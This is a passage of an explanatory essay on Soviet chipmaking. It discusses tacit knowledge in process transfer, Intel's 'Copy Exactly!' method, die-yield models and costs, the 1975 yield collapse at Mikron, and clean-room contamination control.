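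Some of what the group learned could have been written in a letter. The Russian used a much shorter thread and did most of his trial runs at a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time. Other points were harder to convey on paper. The Moscow group's book said that a fatty film such as pork fat helped where the thread touched the crystal, but nobody could describe the right amount. The Russian sometimes greased the thread by drawing it across his nose or behind his ear, and the Glasgow physicists found that only some of them had suitable skin. Above all, they learned patience from their visitor, who would make tiny adjustments for days, whereas they had been accepting a value after a morning's work.

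In a 2010 book, Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational knowledge could be put into words but has not been, perhaps because people are keeping it secret or nobody has thought to ask. The length of the sapphire thread is one example, and the time a wafer may wait before it enters a furnace would be another. Somatic knowledge is a skill of the body or brain, such as riding a bicycle or lining up a mask by eye through a microscope. Collective knowledge belongs to a community, as a language does, and a person can get it only by taking part. Taber (2013), reviewing the book, reports that Collins compares individuals to parasites feeding on this shared knowledge.

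According to Taber, laboratory craft is collective tacit knowledge. The sapphire case only partly supports that, since much of what moved from Moscow to Glasgow was easy to state once somebody had noticed it. The distinction matters for a factory because it can write down relational knowledge as soon as it finds it and can train operators in bodily skills, but it cannot get the judgement of an experienced engineering community from a manual.

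In *Measuring and Managing Technological Knowledge*, Roger Bohn (1994) proposed eight stages of knowledge about a manufacturing process and applied them to each variable separately. At stage one, for example, nobody knows that moisture in a furnace gas affects the oxide. At stage two engineers know that it does, at stage three they can measure the moisture, and at stage four they can hold its average where they want it. At stage five they can keep it within narrow limits, at stage six they know how much a small change matters, and at stage seven they know why. Stage eight is complete knowledge, which no real process reaches.

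*An assessment of knowledge growth stages in organizations* (Alstete, 2007) describes how knowledge changes form as it grows. It is typically written down at stage three, and at stage four it is also built into hardware. A valve that controls the moisture, for example, does part of what an experienced operator used to do. Biologists have seen the same change. Dennis recalls that copying DNA by the polymerase chain reaction once required a technician with "golden hands", whereas laboratories now buy a machine.

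Progress up the scale starts again with each new process, because each one introduces new variables. *From Art to Science in Manufacturing* (Bohn, 2005) describes knowledge of new processes as "riddled with holes". Bohn's earlier article reports that chipmakers routinely raised the yield of a production line from below 40 per cent to above 80 per cent over several years, with hardly any new equipment. They did this by changing procedures, settings and raw materials. They had not made these changes at the start because they did not yet know which ones would help.

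### Copying a process inside Intel

Intel had trouble moving processes even between its own plants, so secrecy and embargoes cannot have been the Soviet Union's only obstacles. For chips with features about 1.5 micrometres wide, Intel usually sent a few experts with the process and let the receiving factory make changes. The factory might choose newer machines, adjust settings to suit its own habits, or switch to a larger wafer. These processes had fewer steps and wider tolerances than later ones, so engineers could trace most faults.

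The next generation, at 1 micrometre, went less smoothly. Engineers checked that the finished devices matched those from the development line, but still allowed changes to the process. The first factory to receive the process was new and roughly matched the development line's yield until the end of the second year, when their yields diverged. Two more factories, already making other products, fitted the process to their existing machines and methods. They fell behind, and special teams spent several months helping them catch up. At 0.8 micrometres, a reliability fault delayed a new factory and a new product by three months, and yields took about a year to match.

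In *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, a review of this experience, Intel engineer Gasser (1998) concluded that uncontrolled engineering innovation could limit output. The factories had instructions but departed from them in ways that looked harmless, because the documents did not show which details mattered.

For the 0.5-micrometre generation, Intel introduced a method called "Copy Exactly!". Factories had to copy everything that might affect the process, unless this was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming advantage. The rule covered the diameter of pipes and the number of bends in them. When some engineers asked to use a different pump with fewer pipe bends while keeping the pressure the same, Intel refused.

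Intel then compared the new line with the old one at four levels, in this order:

- the gas flows, temperatures, pressures and power that went into each machine
- the result of each step, such as the thickness of a film
- small test structures on the wafer
- the finished chip.

When something failed to match, the engineers had to find the cause. They could not compensate by adjusting another setting, for much the same reason that the longer phosphorus step causes trouble in the transistor example. Improvements were welcome, but every line had to adopt them together, normally within a week.

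Two new factories matched the development line's yield from the start, and all three lines then improved together. When Intel found a subtle fault in the metal wiring, its engineers had only two possible causes to check because the lines were otherwise the same. Within a week they traced it to a typing error in a recipe. By the 0.25-micrometre generation, Intel expected a new factory to match the old yield with its first test wafer.

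The rule was unpopular. In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), the transcript of a talk at Stanford, an Intel executive recalls being asked whether the staff could vote on it. With 21 people in the room, he answered that he had 22 votes. He adds that keeping factories identical down to the paint drives many of his people "nuts" because they want to tune their own plant.

These results come from Intel's own engineers, who had reason to present the method favourably, and the comparison was not controlled. Both of the successful 0.5-micrometre factories were new, while the two that had struggled at 1 micrometre already had other products and working habits, so some of the improvement may have come from using new factories. Soviet chips of the 1970s were also much coarser, and Intel's looser method had worked well enough at 1.5 micrometres, so Soviet engineers probably faced fewer of these fine sensitivities.

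Intel had the documents, the original engineers and the right to buy any machine it wanted, but it still could not list in advance everything that mattered to a process. The length of a cooling hose once had a catastrophic effect, and air pressure and the temperature of the rinse water also turned out to matter. By copying everything, Intel reproduced such details in a new factory without anyone having to discover them. A Soviet plant could not do this because its engineers had never worked in the original factory and their country could not freely buy the machines.

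### What Trutko could bring home

A few Soviet engineers did see American laboratories and factories. One was Trutko, who later pressed the ministry to adopt the planar process. He was too ill to give a planned interview, but Nosov gave the Computer History Museum some idea, second-hand, of Trutko's stay at Stanford. Trutko attended lectures by William Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor, and Soviet trainees also visited companies, including Fairchild. Nosov said that the lectures taught them little, because Soviet universities were good and engineers at home already read the American journals closely, and that Trutko got more from talking to leading specialists.

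A factory tour shows a visitor which process a company has chosen and what sort of machines it uses, but the visitor cannot repeat a step until it works. The Glasgow physicists spent about 90 hours in the laboratory with their Russian colleague in a single week, and they needed more than one visit. There is no indication that Trutko or his fellow trainees had comparable practice on Fairchild's production line.

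But it helps to know that a method can work. A physicist told Collins that setting up a helium-neon laser takes so much patience that people would never believe it could work unless they already knew. Researchers in Glasgow kept going through months of failure because they trusted the Russian group. In the early 1960s, the Soviet industry was making several kinds of transistor by different methods, and a well-informed engineer could save it years by saying which method to fund.

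The message spread quickly after Trutko returned. Tsvetov recalled that in 1964 the director of Pulsar came to Leningrad and urged Svetlana to take up the planar process. The transcript spells the director's name "Tzutko", but this is almost certainly Trutko, who according to Nosov took charge of a major semiconductor institute after his return. Management agreed, and Svetlana's engineers then spent two years working out oxidation, diffusion and metal deposition for themselves.

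### Whether the term explains anything

One objection is that "tacit knowledge" may be only a label for whatever is left unexplained. If a copyist has the drawings and still fails, people can easily blame a lack of unwritten knowledge when the real cause was a trade secret, an unsuitable machine or dirty gas. Collins's definitions add to the problem because he counts deliberate concealment among the things that a personal visit can overcome, which makes a trade secret a form of tacit knowledge rather than a rival explanation. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, also questions whether some of Collins's examples support his conclusions.

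The objection is strong against anyone who uses the term "tacit knowledge" only after a failure. It is weaker if the term is limited to knowledge that nobody is hiding, because the competing explanations then lead to different predictions.

| What the copyist lacks | What should end the trouble |
|---|---|
| A trade secret | The maker's full documents, with the same staff and machines |
| A machine or material | The right machine or material, with the same staff and documents |
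| Unwritten knowledge | Work beside people who have done it, or long practice, with the same machines and documents |
| A reason to try | New orders or rewards, with everything else unchanged |

Secrecy explains only part of the difficulty in the laser study. Some scientists were plainly holding back, and one told Collins that he always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". But secrecy can't account for the trouble with the electrodes, because the laboratory that gave out the equations was mistaken about how precise the electrodes needed to be.

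The sapphire measurements are a better test because they rule out the explanation Western physicists had suspected, that the Russians had special crystals. Once the Glasgow group had learned the method, an American-grown crystal gave a similarly high value. Materials still played some part, since the Russian had brought fine Chinese silk thread with him and the group had previously used steel piano wire.

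Dennis describes how designers at Livermore, the second American nuclear weapons laboratory, founded in 1952, had access to all the written knowledge of the first, Los Alamos, but still failed in their first two tests. They were also trying new designs and materials, so inexperience was only one possible cause.

Bohn's yield figures are useful because the equipment stayed nearly constant. When yield doubles on the same machines within one company, where secrecy is not an obstacle, better knowledge is the most likely explanation. The Intel case is harder to interpret. It rules out secrecy and embargo as explanations, but the remedy was to copy the machines as well as the instructions. When knowledge is built into a machine, a country that cannot buy the machine lacks both, so it makes little sense to ask which one was missing. Export controls that treat equipment, technical data and skilled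 people separately run into the same overlap. Licensed transfers to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan come closer to a clean test, because the buyers could get documents, machines and training together.

The time Svetlana took to add a second metal layer has several possible explanations. Tsvetov's evidence counts against secrecy between Soviet plants, but poor oxide and dust could have come from bad gases and dirty rooms as easily as from the wrong settings. Plant records could settle the question. If yield jumped when a new deposition machine or air filter arrived, the plant had lacked equipment. If yield rose gradually on the same machines while engineers varied the settings, they were learning, and another plant should have been able to add a second layer much faster after a visit from them. Tsvetov remembered how long the work took, but he did not say what finally changed.

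## Yield and defects

Chipmakers everywhere watch yield as closely as Svetlana's designers did, because doubling it gives a plant twice as many working chips from the same wafers, furnaces and staff. Yield would also be the best measure of how well Soviet factories performed, but very few Soviet figures were published.

A yield percentage can mislead if the stage it covers isn't given, because a factory loses chips at several stages. Line yield is the share of wafers that get through processing without breaking or failing an inspection. Die yield, also called probe yield, is the share of dies on those wafers that pass the electrical test. Some of the good dies then fail after packaging. Suppose a plant starts 100 wafers with 200 dies on each. It scraps 20 wafers, 30 per cent of the remaining dies pass the probe test, and 80 per cent of those pass again after packaging. The plant ends up with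 3,840 chips from 20,000 dies, and it could accurately report a line yield of 80 per cent, a die yield of 30 per cent or an overall yield of about 19 per cent.

Line yield falls as the number of operations grows. Malin's department counted about 300. If each operation ruins one wafer in 1,000, 74 per cent of the wafers reach the end, but if each ruins one in 200, only 22 per cent do.

### Flaws that fall at random

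The simplest model of die yield assumes that flaws such as dust particles and pinholes land on the wafer at random, independently of each other, and that a single one kills a die. Let W be the area of the wafer, A the area of one die and D the defect density (not the diffusion coefficient, which has the same symbol). The wafer then carries DW flaws. Each flaw misses a given die with probability 1 − A/W, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − A/W) to the power DW. When the die is much smaller than the wafer, this is almost exactly

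Y = exp(−AD)

In the Poisson yield formula, the product AD is the average number of flaws per die. Even when that average is one, 37 per cent of the dies have no flaw, because others have two or more.

A die of 0.5 square centimetres, made at 5 flaws per square centimetre, has 2.5 flaws on average and yields about 8 per cent. If a copyist has to widen the margins in the layout because the plant's overlay is poor, and the die becomes a tenth longer and a tenth wider, its yield drops to 5 per cent. Fewer dies also fit on the wafer, so the number of good dies per wafer falls by about half.

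Defect density (D) depends on the chip's design as well as the factory. A conducting particle 3 micrometres across can short-circuit two wires 2 micrometres apart, but not wires 6 micrometres apart. A factory can therefore lower D by keeping its lines coarse, as the Soviet factories did. But coarse lines make the die larger, and doubling every dimension quadruples its area (A).

### Flaws that come in clusters

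Flaws on real wafers tend to cluster. Tweezers scratch a row of dies, a drop of dirty rinse water dries on one part of the wafer, or a furnace sheds particles over one batch but not the next. Clustered flaws ruin fewer dies than the same number of scattered flaws, because ten flaws in one die still ruin only that die.

Suppose that half of a plant's wafers have 1 flaw per square centimetre and the other half have 9, so the average is still 5. The 0.5-square-centimetre die yields 61 per cent on the good wafers and 1 per cent on the bad ones, or 31 per cent overall. The Poisson formula gives 8 per cent when applied to the average.

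In 1964 B. T. Murphy of Bell Laboratories proposed averaging the Poisson formula over all the defect densities that occur in a plant:

Y = ∫ exp(−AD) f(D) dD

Here f(D) describes how often each density occurs. If f(D) is a triangle that rises from zero to a peak at the average density D₀ and falls back to zero at 2D₀, the integral gives the formula usually called Murphy's model:

Y = [(1 − exp(−AD₀)) / (AD₀)]²

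The triangle is convenient but arbitrary. A more flexible choice, the gamma distribution, leads to the negative binomial model:

Y = (1 + AD₀/α)^(−α)

A small α means that the flaws are tightly clustered, and as α grows the formula approaches the Poisson formula. A plant can estimate α by counting how often neighbouring dies work or fail together.

| Model, at an average of 5 flaws per square centimetre | Die of 0.5 cm² | Die of 0.125 cm² |
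|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 8% | 54% |
| Murphy | 13% | 55% |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | 20% | 58% |
| Negative binomial, α = 1 | 29% | 62% |

The choice of model has little effect on the predicted yield of the small die, but it changes the prediction for the large one more than threefold. An engineer who uses the Poisson formula to predict a large chip's yield from measurements on small chips will therefore underestimate it if the flaws cluster.

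### The 1975 collapse at Mikron

These formulas leave out systematic faults in the process itself, such as an oxide that is too thin everywhere. These faults can ruin every die on a wafer, or every die in one region, no matter how clean the room is. Engineers usually account for them with a separate factor, Yₛ, the share of dies that escape systematic faults. The Poisson formula then becomes Y = Yₛ exp(−AD).

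A plant that makes chips of different sizes can separate losses caused by random flaws from those caused by systematic faults. If dies of 0.1 square centimetres yield 36 per cent and dies of 0.2 square centimetres, made by the same process, yield 22 per cent, the drop implies about 5 random flaws per square centimetre. Extending the trend to zero area gives a yield of about 60 per cent, so systematic faults ruin the other 40 per cent, and better air filters would not reduce that loss.

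Mikron suffered a severe systematic fault in 1975. N. M. Lukanov, whose memoir describes the phosphorus trichloride method, by then headed the department that had developed the 500 series and the related 100 and 700 series, fast logic chips for the Elbrus-2 missile-defence supercomputer. He came back from holiday to find that the yield of every type had collapsed. Many transistors leaked current or had short-circuited. The institute's director told him that the Communist Party's Central Committee was telephoning every week to ask about deliveries.

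A rumour blamed Lukanov's process, which used extremely thin doped layers. The Integral plant in Minsk had supposedly replaced it with a version that used deeper layers. But an investigating commission visited the plant and found that its warehouse held chips made by the original process, and that the trial batch with deeper layers was the one that leaked.

Several changes at Mikron caused the trouble. The workshop had replaced one kind of deposited oxide with another without telling the designers. Management had also introduced pay by results in the lithography section and begun to check strictly how far the printed pattern's dimensions drifted. The staff responded by hardening the photoresist so much that they could remove it only with hot ammonia solution. The ammonia etched pits in the silicon too small to see in an ordinary microscope. At the next stage, phosphorus diffused down along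 the pits and pierced the thin base of the transistor.

The diffusion section had a similar bonus. Its staff made their wafers more uniform by using more dopant than the recipe allowed, which damaged the crystal and created more places for pits to form. So each section improved the result it was paid for, and the chips failed. Lukanov says it took him about two months to fix the problem, partly because the chief engineer had sent in new people with ideas of their own.

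The Minsk plant's success with the same recipe supports Lukanov's view that the recipe was sound, though he was defending his own process. He left the institute that summer. His explanation did not involve dust.

### What a good chip costs

A factory pays to process a whole wafer, whether or not the dies on it work. If a wafer costs C and carries n dies, each good die costs C/(nY). Packaging and final testing add a cost P for every die that passes the probe test. If a share F of the packaged chips then passes, the cost of a finished chip is

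(C/(nY) + P) / F

Webre gives average American figures for 1983, taken from industry data, for a 64-kilobit memory chip. A wafer carried 313 dies and cost $120 to process and test, and packaging and final testing added $0.39 per chip.

| Probe yield | Good dies per wafer | Wafer cost per good die | Cost per finished chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 110 | $1.10 | $2.14 |
| 40% | 125 | $0.96 | $1.93 |
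| 45% | 141 | $0.85 | $1.78 |

The last column gives Webre's totals, which are higher than the wafer and packaging costs combined. The arithmetic is correct only if about 30 per cent of the packaged chips also failed.

Raising the yield from 35 to 45 per cent cut the cost by almost a fifth. The effect is much stronger at lower yields. With the same costs and the same final losses, the chip would cost about $4.20 at a probe yield of 15 per cent and $6 at 10 per cent. The figures also suggest that an ordinary American plant had between 3 and 4 defects per square centimetre. This estimate assumes 4-inch wafers, which would make each die about a quarter of a square centimetre, and applies the Poisson formula to a yield of 40 per cent.

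Such differences decided whether American firms survived. Webre cites an estimate that Japanese producers had a 65 per cent advantage in final yield on this chip. A Soviet plant did not face bankruptcy, and a missile-defence project could pay for many bad dies, but low yield still used up capacity. With the same number of furnaces, a plant that gets 15 good dies out of 100 supplies a third as many chips as one that gets 45, however much the buyer pays.

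### One processor on several chips

The same arithmetic explains why a plant with many defects might prefer bit-slice processors. A wafer might have room for 80 processors of 0.5 square centimetres each. With 5 randomly scattered flaws per square centimetre, 8 per cent of the dies would work, giving six or seven processors per wafer. If the designer divided each processor's circuit among four equal dies, about 53 per cent of the dies would work. The wafer would then supply 171 good dies, enough for nearly 43 processors.

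Splitting the circuit helps because the factory can sort the dies. If one quarter of a large chip is bad, the factory has to throw away the three good quarters too, whereas it can replace a bad separate die with a good one from anywhere on the wafer. The probability that four particular dies all work is still 0.535 to the fourth power, or 8 per cent.

Whether the three extra packages are worth their cost depends on the defect density. The table below uses Webre's costs for the wafer and the packages and leaves out failures at final test.

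| Flaws per cm² | One large chip | Four small chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $18.66 | $4.36 |
| 1 | $2.86 | $3.26 |

A plant should split the chip only if it has more than about 1.35 flaws per square centimetre, the level at which splitting it costs the same as making it whole.

The advantage of slices is smaller in practice because each needs its own contact pads and output circuits, so the four together take more silicon than the single chip. If each slice occupies 0.15 square centimetres rather than 0.125, the wafer gives about 31 processors instead of 43. Clustered flaws reduce the advantage further. In the negative binomial model with α = 2, four equal slices give about three times as many processors as the single chip, compared with six and a half times in the Poisson model.

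Splitting a processor into slices also creates problems for the buyer. Four 40-pin packages have 160 connections to solder instead of 40, and any of them can fail later. The board must be larger, and signals between slices must pass through an output circuit, a pin, a track on the board and another pin. When a 16-bit processor built from four slices adds two numbers, a carry may have to cross between chips three times before the result is ready.

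*Soviet Advanced Technology*, Wolcott's 1993 dissertation on Soviet high-performance computing, describes how the designers of the Elbrus-2 tried to recover some of the lost speed by mounting eight to ten dies on a single base, to speed up the connections between them. About half of the processor's logic was in these modules. But this partly undoes the benefit of sorting, because one die found to be bad after mounting spoils the whole module unless it can be replaced. If 95 per cent of the mounted dies work, only about 60 per cent of ten-die modules will.

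For this reason, the CIA thought the many bit-slice designs in the Soviet range reflected weak production. Its analysts acknowledged that single-chip processors were cheaper, smaller and more reliable once a factory could make them. They reported that in 1985 Soviet industry was making single-chip 16-bit processors only in low volume, while multi-chip 16-bit processors were in series production. Poor yields on large dies would explain this difference.

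Soviet designers may have had other reasons for making bit-slice chips. American firms made them too, mainly in bipolar technology, which was fast but bulky. Computer designers could combine slices to get the word length they needed. The CIA lists airborne processors and equipment for Ryad computers among the uses of Soviet microprocessors, and speed or flexibility could justify the extra packages there. These reasons apply less to metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) chips, which are slower but fit more transistors into the same area. The Soviet MOS slices, which Western firms did not bother to make, are therefore the strongest part of the CIA's case.

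But the K580 was a single-chip MOS processor, so weak fabrication did not rule out single-chip processors altogether. It more likely limited how large a die a plant could make before too many were defective. The CIA inferred all of this from the range of products and had no yield measurements to check it against.

### The surviving Soviet figures

*Progress in the Production of Semiconductors in the USSR and Eastern Europe* (1974), a CIA memo for American export-control officials, calls information on yield at individual plants "practically non-existent". The agency's analysts added up estimates for each plant and arrived at a Soviet output of 45 million single-piece silicon circuits and 40 million hybrid circuits in 1972. They suspected that only a fraction of these were usable, because civilian equipment needed at most 8 million and few military systems seemed to contain integrated circuits.

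The calculation doesn't support a yield estimate of about 10 per cent, because the analysts could have overestimated production or underestimated military demand. The second error is quite likely, given the industry's early focus on military equipment.

The memo also reports that a factory had to strip three unfinished R-20 computers, a model in the Ryad family, for the parts to complete one that worked. The chips in those machines had presumably passed their maker's tests, so these failures would not have shown up in any plant's yield. The CIA described the chip testers built in the Soviet bloc as simple, manual machines that gave only a pass or fail and did not test chips at working speed. Lenient tests raise the reported yield and let bad chips reach customers. A reported Soviet yield of 30 per cent might therefore mean fewer good chips than the same yield at an American plant.

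Lukanov gives the only yield percentage for a named Soviet product. He writes that 15 to 30 per cent of the 100, 500 and 700 series chips were good, depending on their complexity, and calls this a clear success for a start. His department supplied the chips from 1971, and a Mikron workshop later joined in, until the collapse of 1975. He wrote decades later and does not give the die area or the stage of testing.

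The yield percentage is little guide to how clean the plant was unless the die area is also known. If a die measured 5 square millimetres and random flaws caused all the failures, yields of 15 to 30 per cent would require between 24 and 38 flaws per square centimetre. A die of 10 square millimetres would have the same yields with half as many flaws per square centimetre. For a die of 50 square millimetres, the Poisson formula gives only about six working dies in a million, even at 24 flaws per square centimetre.

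Random flaws may not have caused all the failures. Lukanov's photographs show chips with between 38 and 260 components, nearly a sevenfold range, but the yields differ only by a factor of two. If the simplest chip yielded 30 per cent, the most complex yielded 15 per cent, and random losses depended on the number of components, then about two-thirds of the dies failed for reasons unrelated to complexity, such as a bad process step. This inference is rough because Lukanov does not match yields to chips, and die area probably varied less than the number of components. But it fits his description of a process that depended on very thin layers and went wrong when people changed it.

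Yields of 15 to 30 per cent were not unusual for a new chip in the West either. Webre notes that up to 85 or 90 per cent of the dies of a new device could fail. Kiel University's *Yield Development* describes anonymous company data released in 2003 in a study for Sematech, the American chip industry's research consortium. Some companies started production at yields of 10 to 20 per cent, and some had their yields suddenly collapse for reasons they could not at first explain. However, a new American chip of the 1980s had many thousands of components, while Lukanov's had a few hundred at most, so similar yields do not mean that the plants were equally good. Lukanov also does not say whether the yield rose between 1971 and 1975, as it normally does with experience.

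The later evidence is qualitative. Wolcott reports that the electronics ministry was notorious for making a few prototypes, getting a state commission to approve them, and then struggling to make reliable chips in quantity. The makers of the Elbrus had to fight for chips every year, and ministers often ended up signing an agreement on how many each factory would get. In the early 1990s, when orders had become irregular, chips that a plant made after a pause were often defective.

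| Device | Date | Place | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All single-piece circuits | 1972 | Whole country | Usable share of 45 million unknown, probably "only a fraction" | CIA, estimate |
| 100, 500 and 700 series logic chips | 1971–75 | Mikron and its institute | 15–30% good | Lukanov, memoir |
| The same chips | 1975 | Mikron | Yield collapsed; repair took about two months | Lukanov, memoir |
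| Part of the Kronos processor, 30,000 transistors, 3-micrometre process | Later 1980s | Kristall, Kiev | No usable chip after about four years | Wolcott, dissertation |
| El-90 processor, 500,000 transistors, 1.5-micrometre process | About 1990 | Institute behind Angstrem | Some partial chips, no complete working one | Wolcott, dissertation |

The two failures that Wolcott describes have different causes. The Kronos chip reportedly contained many errors, which suggests a faulty design, and a chip with a design error doesn't work even on a perfect wafer. Some people involved also suspected that Kristall was in no hurry to finish, because the project brought it more than a million roubles a year. The El-90 is better evidence of a manufacturing limit. Wolcott attributes its failure to the institute being unable to produce chips reliably at 1.5 micrometres, and the partial chips show that the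 institute's engineers could get some of the design to work.

This evidence is not enough to calculate an average Soviet yield. Lukanov's chips had priority and skilled attention, which should have raised their yield, but they were also much harder to make than the logic chips most plants produced. Yields at ordinary plants could therefore have been higher or lower.

Output figures still give a rough limit on how much yield explains. Non-Communist companies shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, according to an American market estimate. The CIA suspected from fragmentary information that Soviet output was between a hundred and a thousand times smaller, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000. If Western plants had a yield of 50 per cent and Soviet plants only 5 per cent, yield would account for a factor of ten. Although this compares one country with many, a factor of ten to a hundred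 would remain, so Soviet plants must also have processed far less silicon for microprocessors.

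## Clean rooms and pure materials

Many of the flaws that ruin dies come from contamination. The yield formulas treat a flaw as a point on the wafer, but to reduce the number of flaws, engineers have to find out what they consist of and how they got there. Dust is a familiar contaminant, and imec's *Inside the cleanroom*, an introduction by a Belgian chip research centre, also lists hair, skin cells, microbes and chemical vapours. Other contaminants arrive dissolved in water and acids, or inside the silicon itself, so air filters cannot stop them.

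| Source | What reaches the wafer | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Air | Dust, smoke, vapours | A particle blocks the light in lithography and leaves a gap or a bridge in the pattern |
| People | Skin flakes, hair, salt from sweat | Spoiled patterns, unstable transistors |
| Rinse water | Dissolved salts, bacteria | Charged atoms in the oxide, residue where drops dry |
| Furnace gases | Moisture, oil, stray oxygen | Oxide of the wrong thickness, uneven doping |
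| Acids, solvents, photoresist | Metals, undissolved grains | Leaking transistors, pinholes |
| The silicon crystal | Metals, unwanted dopants, misplaced atoms | Wrong resistance, short circuits through thin layers |

Nabokova (2022), in *Струи в вакууме*, an article about a Russian machine for washing wafers, attributes up to half of all rejected chips to microscopic contamination. Given the article's subject, that figure is likely to be on the high side, and the share must vary a great deal between plants.

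Coarse lines protect a chip from some dust, but particles too small to bridge them can still damage the oxide, which is much thinner than the lines are wide. In the process described in *Clean Rooms*, a set of University of Utah lecture slides, the lines are 0.5 micrometres wide and the thinnest oxide is 10 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), a fiftieth of that width. The K580's lines were 6 micrometres wide, and oxides of its generation were typically about 100 nanometres thick. A particle half a micrometre across could not bridge two such lines, but it was five times as thick as the oxide and could easily leave a hole in it.

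### A trace of salt

Sodium damages a MOS transistor by shifting the voltage at which it switches, without making a hole in the oxide. The transistor's gate is a conducting plate on top of a thin oxide, and current flows through the silicon underneath only when the gate voltage passes a certain value, called the switching voltage. Sodium ions are positively charged, so if they collect in the oxide near the silicon, they act like a small extra voltage on the gate.

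The size of the effect follows from the capacitance of the oxide, the charge it holds per volt. For each square centimetre this is

C = ε/d

where ε is a constant of silicon dioxide, 3.45 × 10⁻¹³ farads per centimetre, and d is the thickness. An oxide 100 nanometres (10⁻⁵ centimetres) thick therefore has a capacitance of 3.45 × 10⁻⁸ farads. Suppose that it contains 10¹¹ sodium ions per square centimetre, about one for every 7,000 atoms on the silicon surface. Each ion carries 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, so together they carry 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ coulombs, and the switching voltage shifts by

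1.6 × 10⁻⁸ / 3.45 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 0.46 volts

With this much sodium contamination, a transistor designed to switch on at 1 volt switches on at 0.54 volts. With a little over twice as much sodium, it never switches off.

Sodium ions in the gate oxide have their full effect when they lie next to the silicon and almost none when they lie close to the gate. Heat and a positive gate voltage drive them toward the silicon, so a transistor can pass its test and drift out of range months later. Early MOS chips mostly used transistors that work with a negative gate voltage, which draws the sodium away from the silicon. The K580 used the faster type that works with a positive voltage, which a plant could not make at all until it controlled sodium. Sodium matters less in bipolar chips, such as Mikron's 500 series, because the main current flows deeper in the silicon.

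A 76-millimetre wafer with 10¹¹ sodium ions on each square centimetre carries less than half a billionth of a gram of salt. A grain of table salt 0.3 millimetres on a side could contaminate about 130,000 wafers to this level. Rinse water with four parts of sodium per billion leaves the same amount if a film a hundredth of a millimetre thick dries on the wafer. Tap water often contains thousands of times more sodium than that. Later cleaning removes much of the sodium if the cleaning acids are purer than the rinse water.

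### Filters, suits and rules

In 1960, dust was already reducing the yield of the first integrated circuits, mostly during lithography. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Clean Bench*, Fairchild used a ventilated hood with slightly higher air pressure than the room, so that air flowed out and kept dust from entering. Kodak did the same when it developed photoresist. Yet according to the caption of a Fairchild photograph from about that time, in the Computer History Museum's *Wafer fabrication area*, operators in the 1960s could wear street clothes because the features on a chip were much larger than typical dust. The two accounts would be consistent if the hood protected the wafer where dust did the most harm and the rest of the room was ordinary.

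Hoods protect a wafer only while it is under them. Willis Whitfield developed rooms that were clean throughout in the early 1960s, as part of nuclear weapons work at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Chip History's *The 1st Cleanroom* explains that earlier "clean" rooms were air-conditioned rooms in which turbulent air kept circulating the same particles. In Whitfield's design, air enters through filters, crosses the room in one direction and leaves. Ingenia's *How does that work?* compares the filters to industrial-scale versions of those in a modern vacuum cleaner.

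Filtered air removes dust much faster when it flows in one direction than when it mixes with the air already in the room. Air moving down from the ceiling at 0.45 metres per second sweeps a room 3 metres high in about seven seconds. When the air mixes, it dilutes the dust instead of pushing it out, and a room with 20 air changes an hour needs almost 14 minutes to lose 99 per cent of the particles stirred up in it.

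A 1963 American standard graded rooms by the number of particles of half a micrometre or larger in a cubic foot of air, about 28 litres. A class 100 room may have at most 100 such particles per cubic foot. Modern chip plants went down to class 1. Kiel University's *Cleanrooms* shows a cross-section of such a plant, in which the room where people make chips is a small part of the building. Most of the rest moves and filters the air and keeps its temperature and humidity constant.

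Temperature matters because masks expand as they warm. A 76-millimetre mask of ordinary glass grows about half a micrometre more per degree than the silicon beneath it. A drift of two degrees between one layer and the next can add a micrometre of overlay error from edge to edge, even in dust-free air.

A clean room's class describes its air, which is often measured when nobody is working. Suppose a room has 20 square metres of filtered ceiling, which supplies about 19,000 cubic feet of air a minute at the speed above. If two operators in ordinary clothes walk in and each sheds a million particles a minute, they add about 105 particles to each cubic foot, assuming the particles spread evenly. The room then fails class 100 even if its filters are perfect. If the operators wear suits that hold back 95 per cent of the particles, they add about five per cubic foot.

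The suits work only if staff wear them properly, and the other rules also depend on staff following them. Staff have to change in an airlock, keep the doors shut, and leave paper, cosmetics and cigarettes outside. They must move slowly, and they must never lean over an open wafer, because the descending air would carry anything that falls from them onto it. Counting particles in the air also does not detect dirty tweezers or iron in a bottle of acid.

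### Staros's calculator

Soviet plants had sealed work areas early on. N. M. Lukanov, the engineer who later restored Mikron's yield after it collapsed, mentions that the institute behind Mikron had a *germozona*, or sealed zone, when its British diffusion furnaces arrived in the second half of 1966. He does not give the zone's cleanliness class or say how staff behaved in it.

The most specific claim that contamination stopped production concerns the Leningrad design bureau of Filipp Staros, formerly Alfred Sarant. The bureau designed a calculator that Tsvetov, the Svetlana engineer, called excellent, but could not produce it in quantity. Tsvetov told the Computer History Museum that poor clean rooms were one of the main reasons, and also mentioned impure chemicals and an inadequate process. His explanation makes technical sense because the bureau worked with MOS transistors, the type most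 sensitive to sodium.

The minister wanted hundreds of thousands of calculators. In June 1973 he sent a commission to Leningrad under a deputy minister, and it merged Staros's bureau with Svetlana's own bureau. Tsvetov took over as director, brought in process engineers, built clean rooms and looked for better materials. By his account, the bureau had been making five or six calculators a month, and in 1973 the merged organisation made 2,000.

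That is an enormous improvement, but it can't all be credited to the clean rooms, because the people, materials and management changed in the same few months and Svetlana already had experience of mass production. Tsvetov thought that Staros's designers had looked down on process work, an attitude new managers could correct without building anything. Tsvetov was also hardly a neutral witness. He sat on the commission that gave him Staros's job, and he acknowledged that party officials in Leningrad had wanted to be rid of Staros for reasons unrelated to contamination.

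Other accounts show that Soviet engineers could control the conditions in a room very tightly for high-priority work. In the early 1980s Tsvetov visited the workshop in Minsk where Planar built lithography machines. It lay eight metres below ground to escape vibration, and the staff kept its temperature within half a degree. But Mikron, one of the best-equipped Soviet chip plants, opened the country's first domestically built class 10 room only in 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up. By then, class 10 rooms were ordinary in leading foreign plants.

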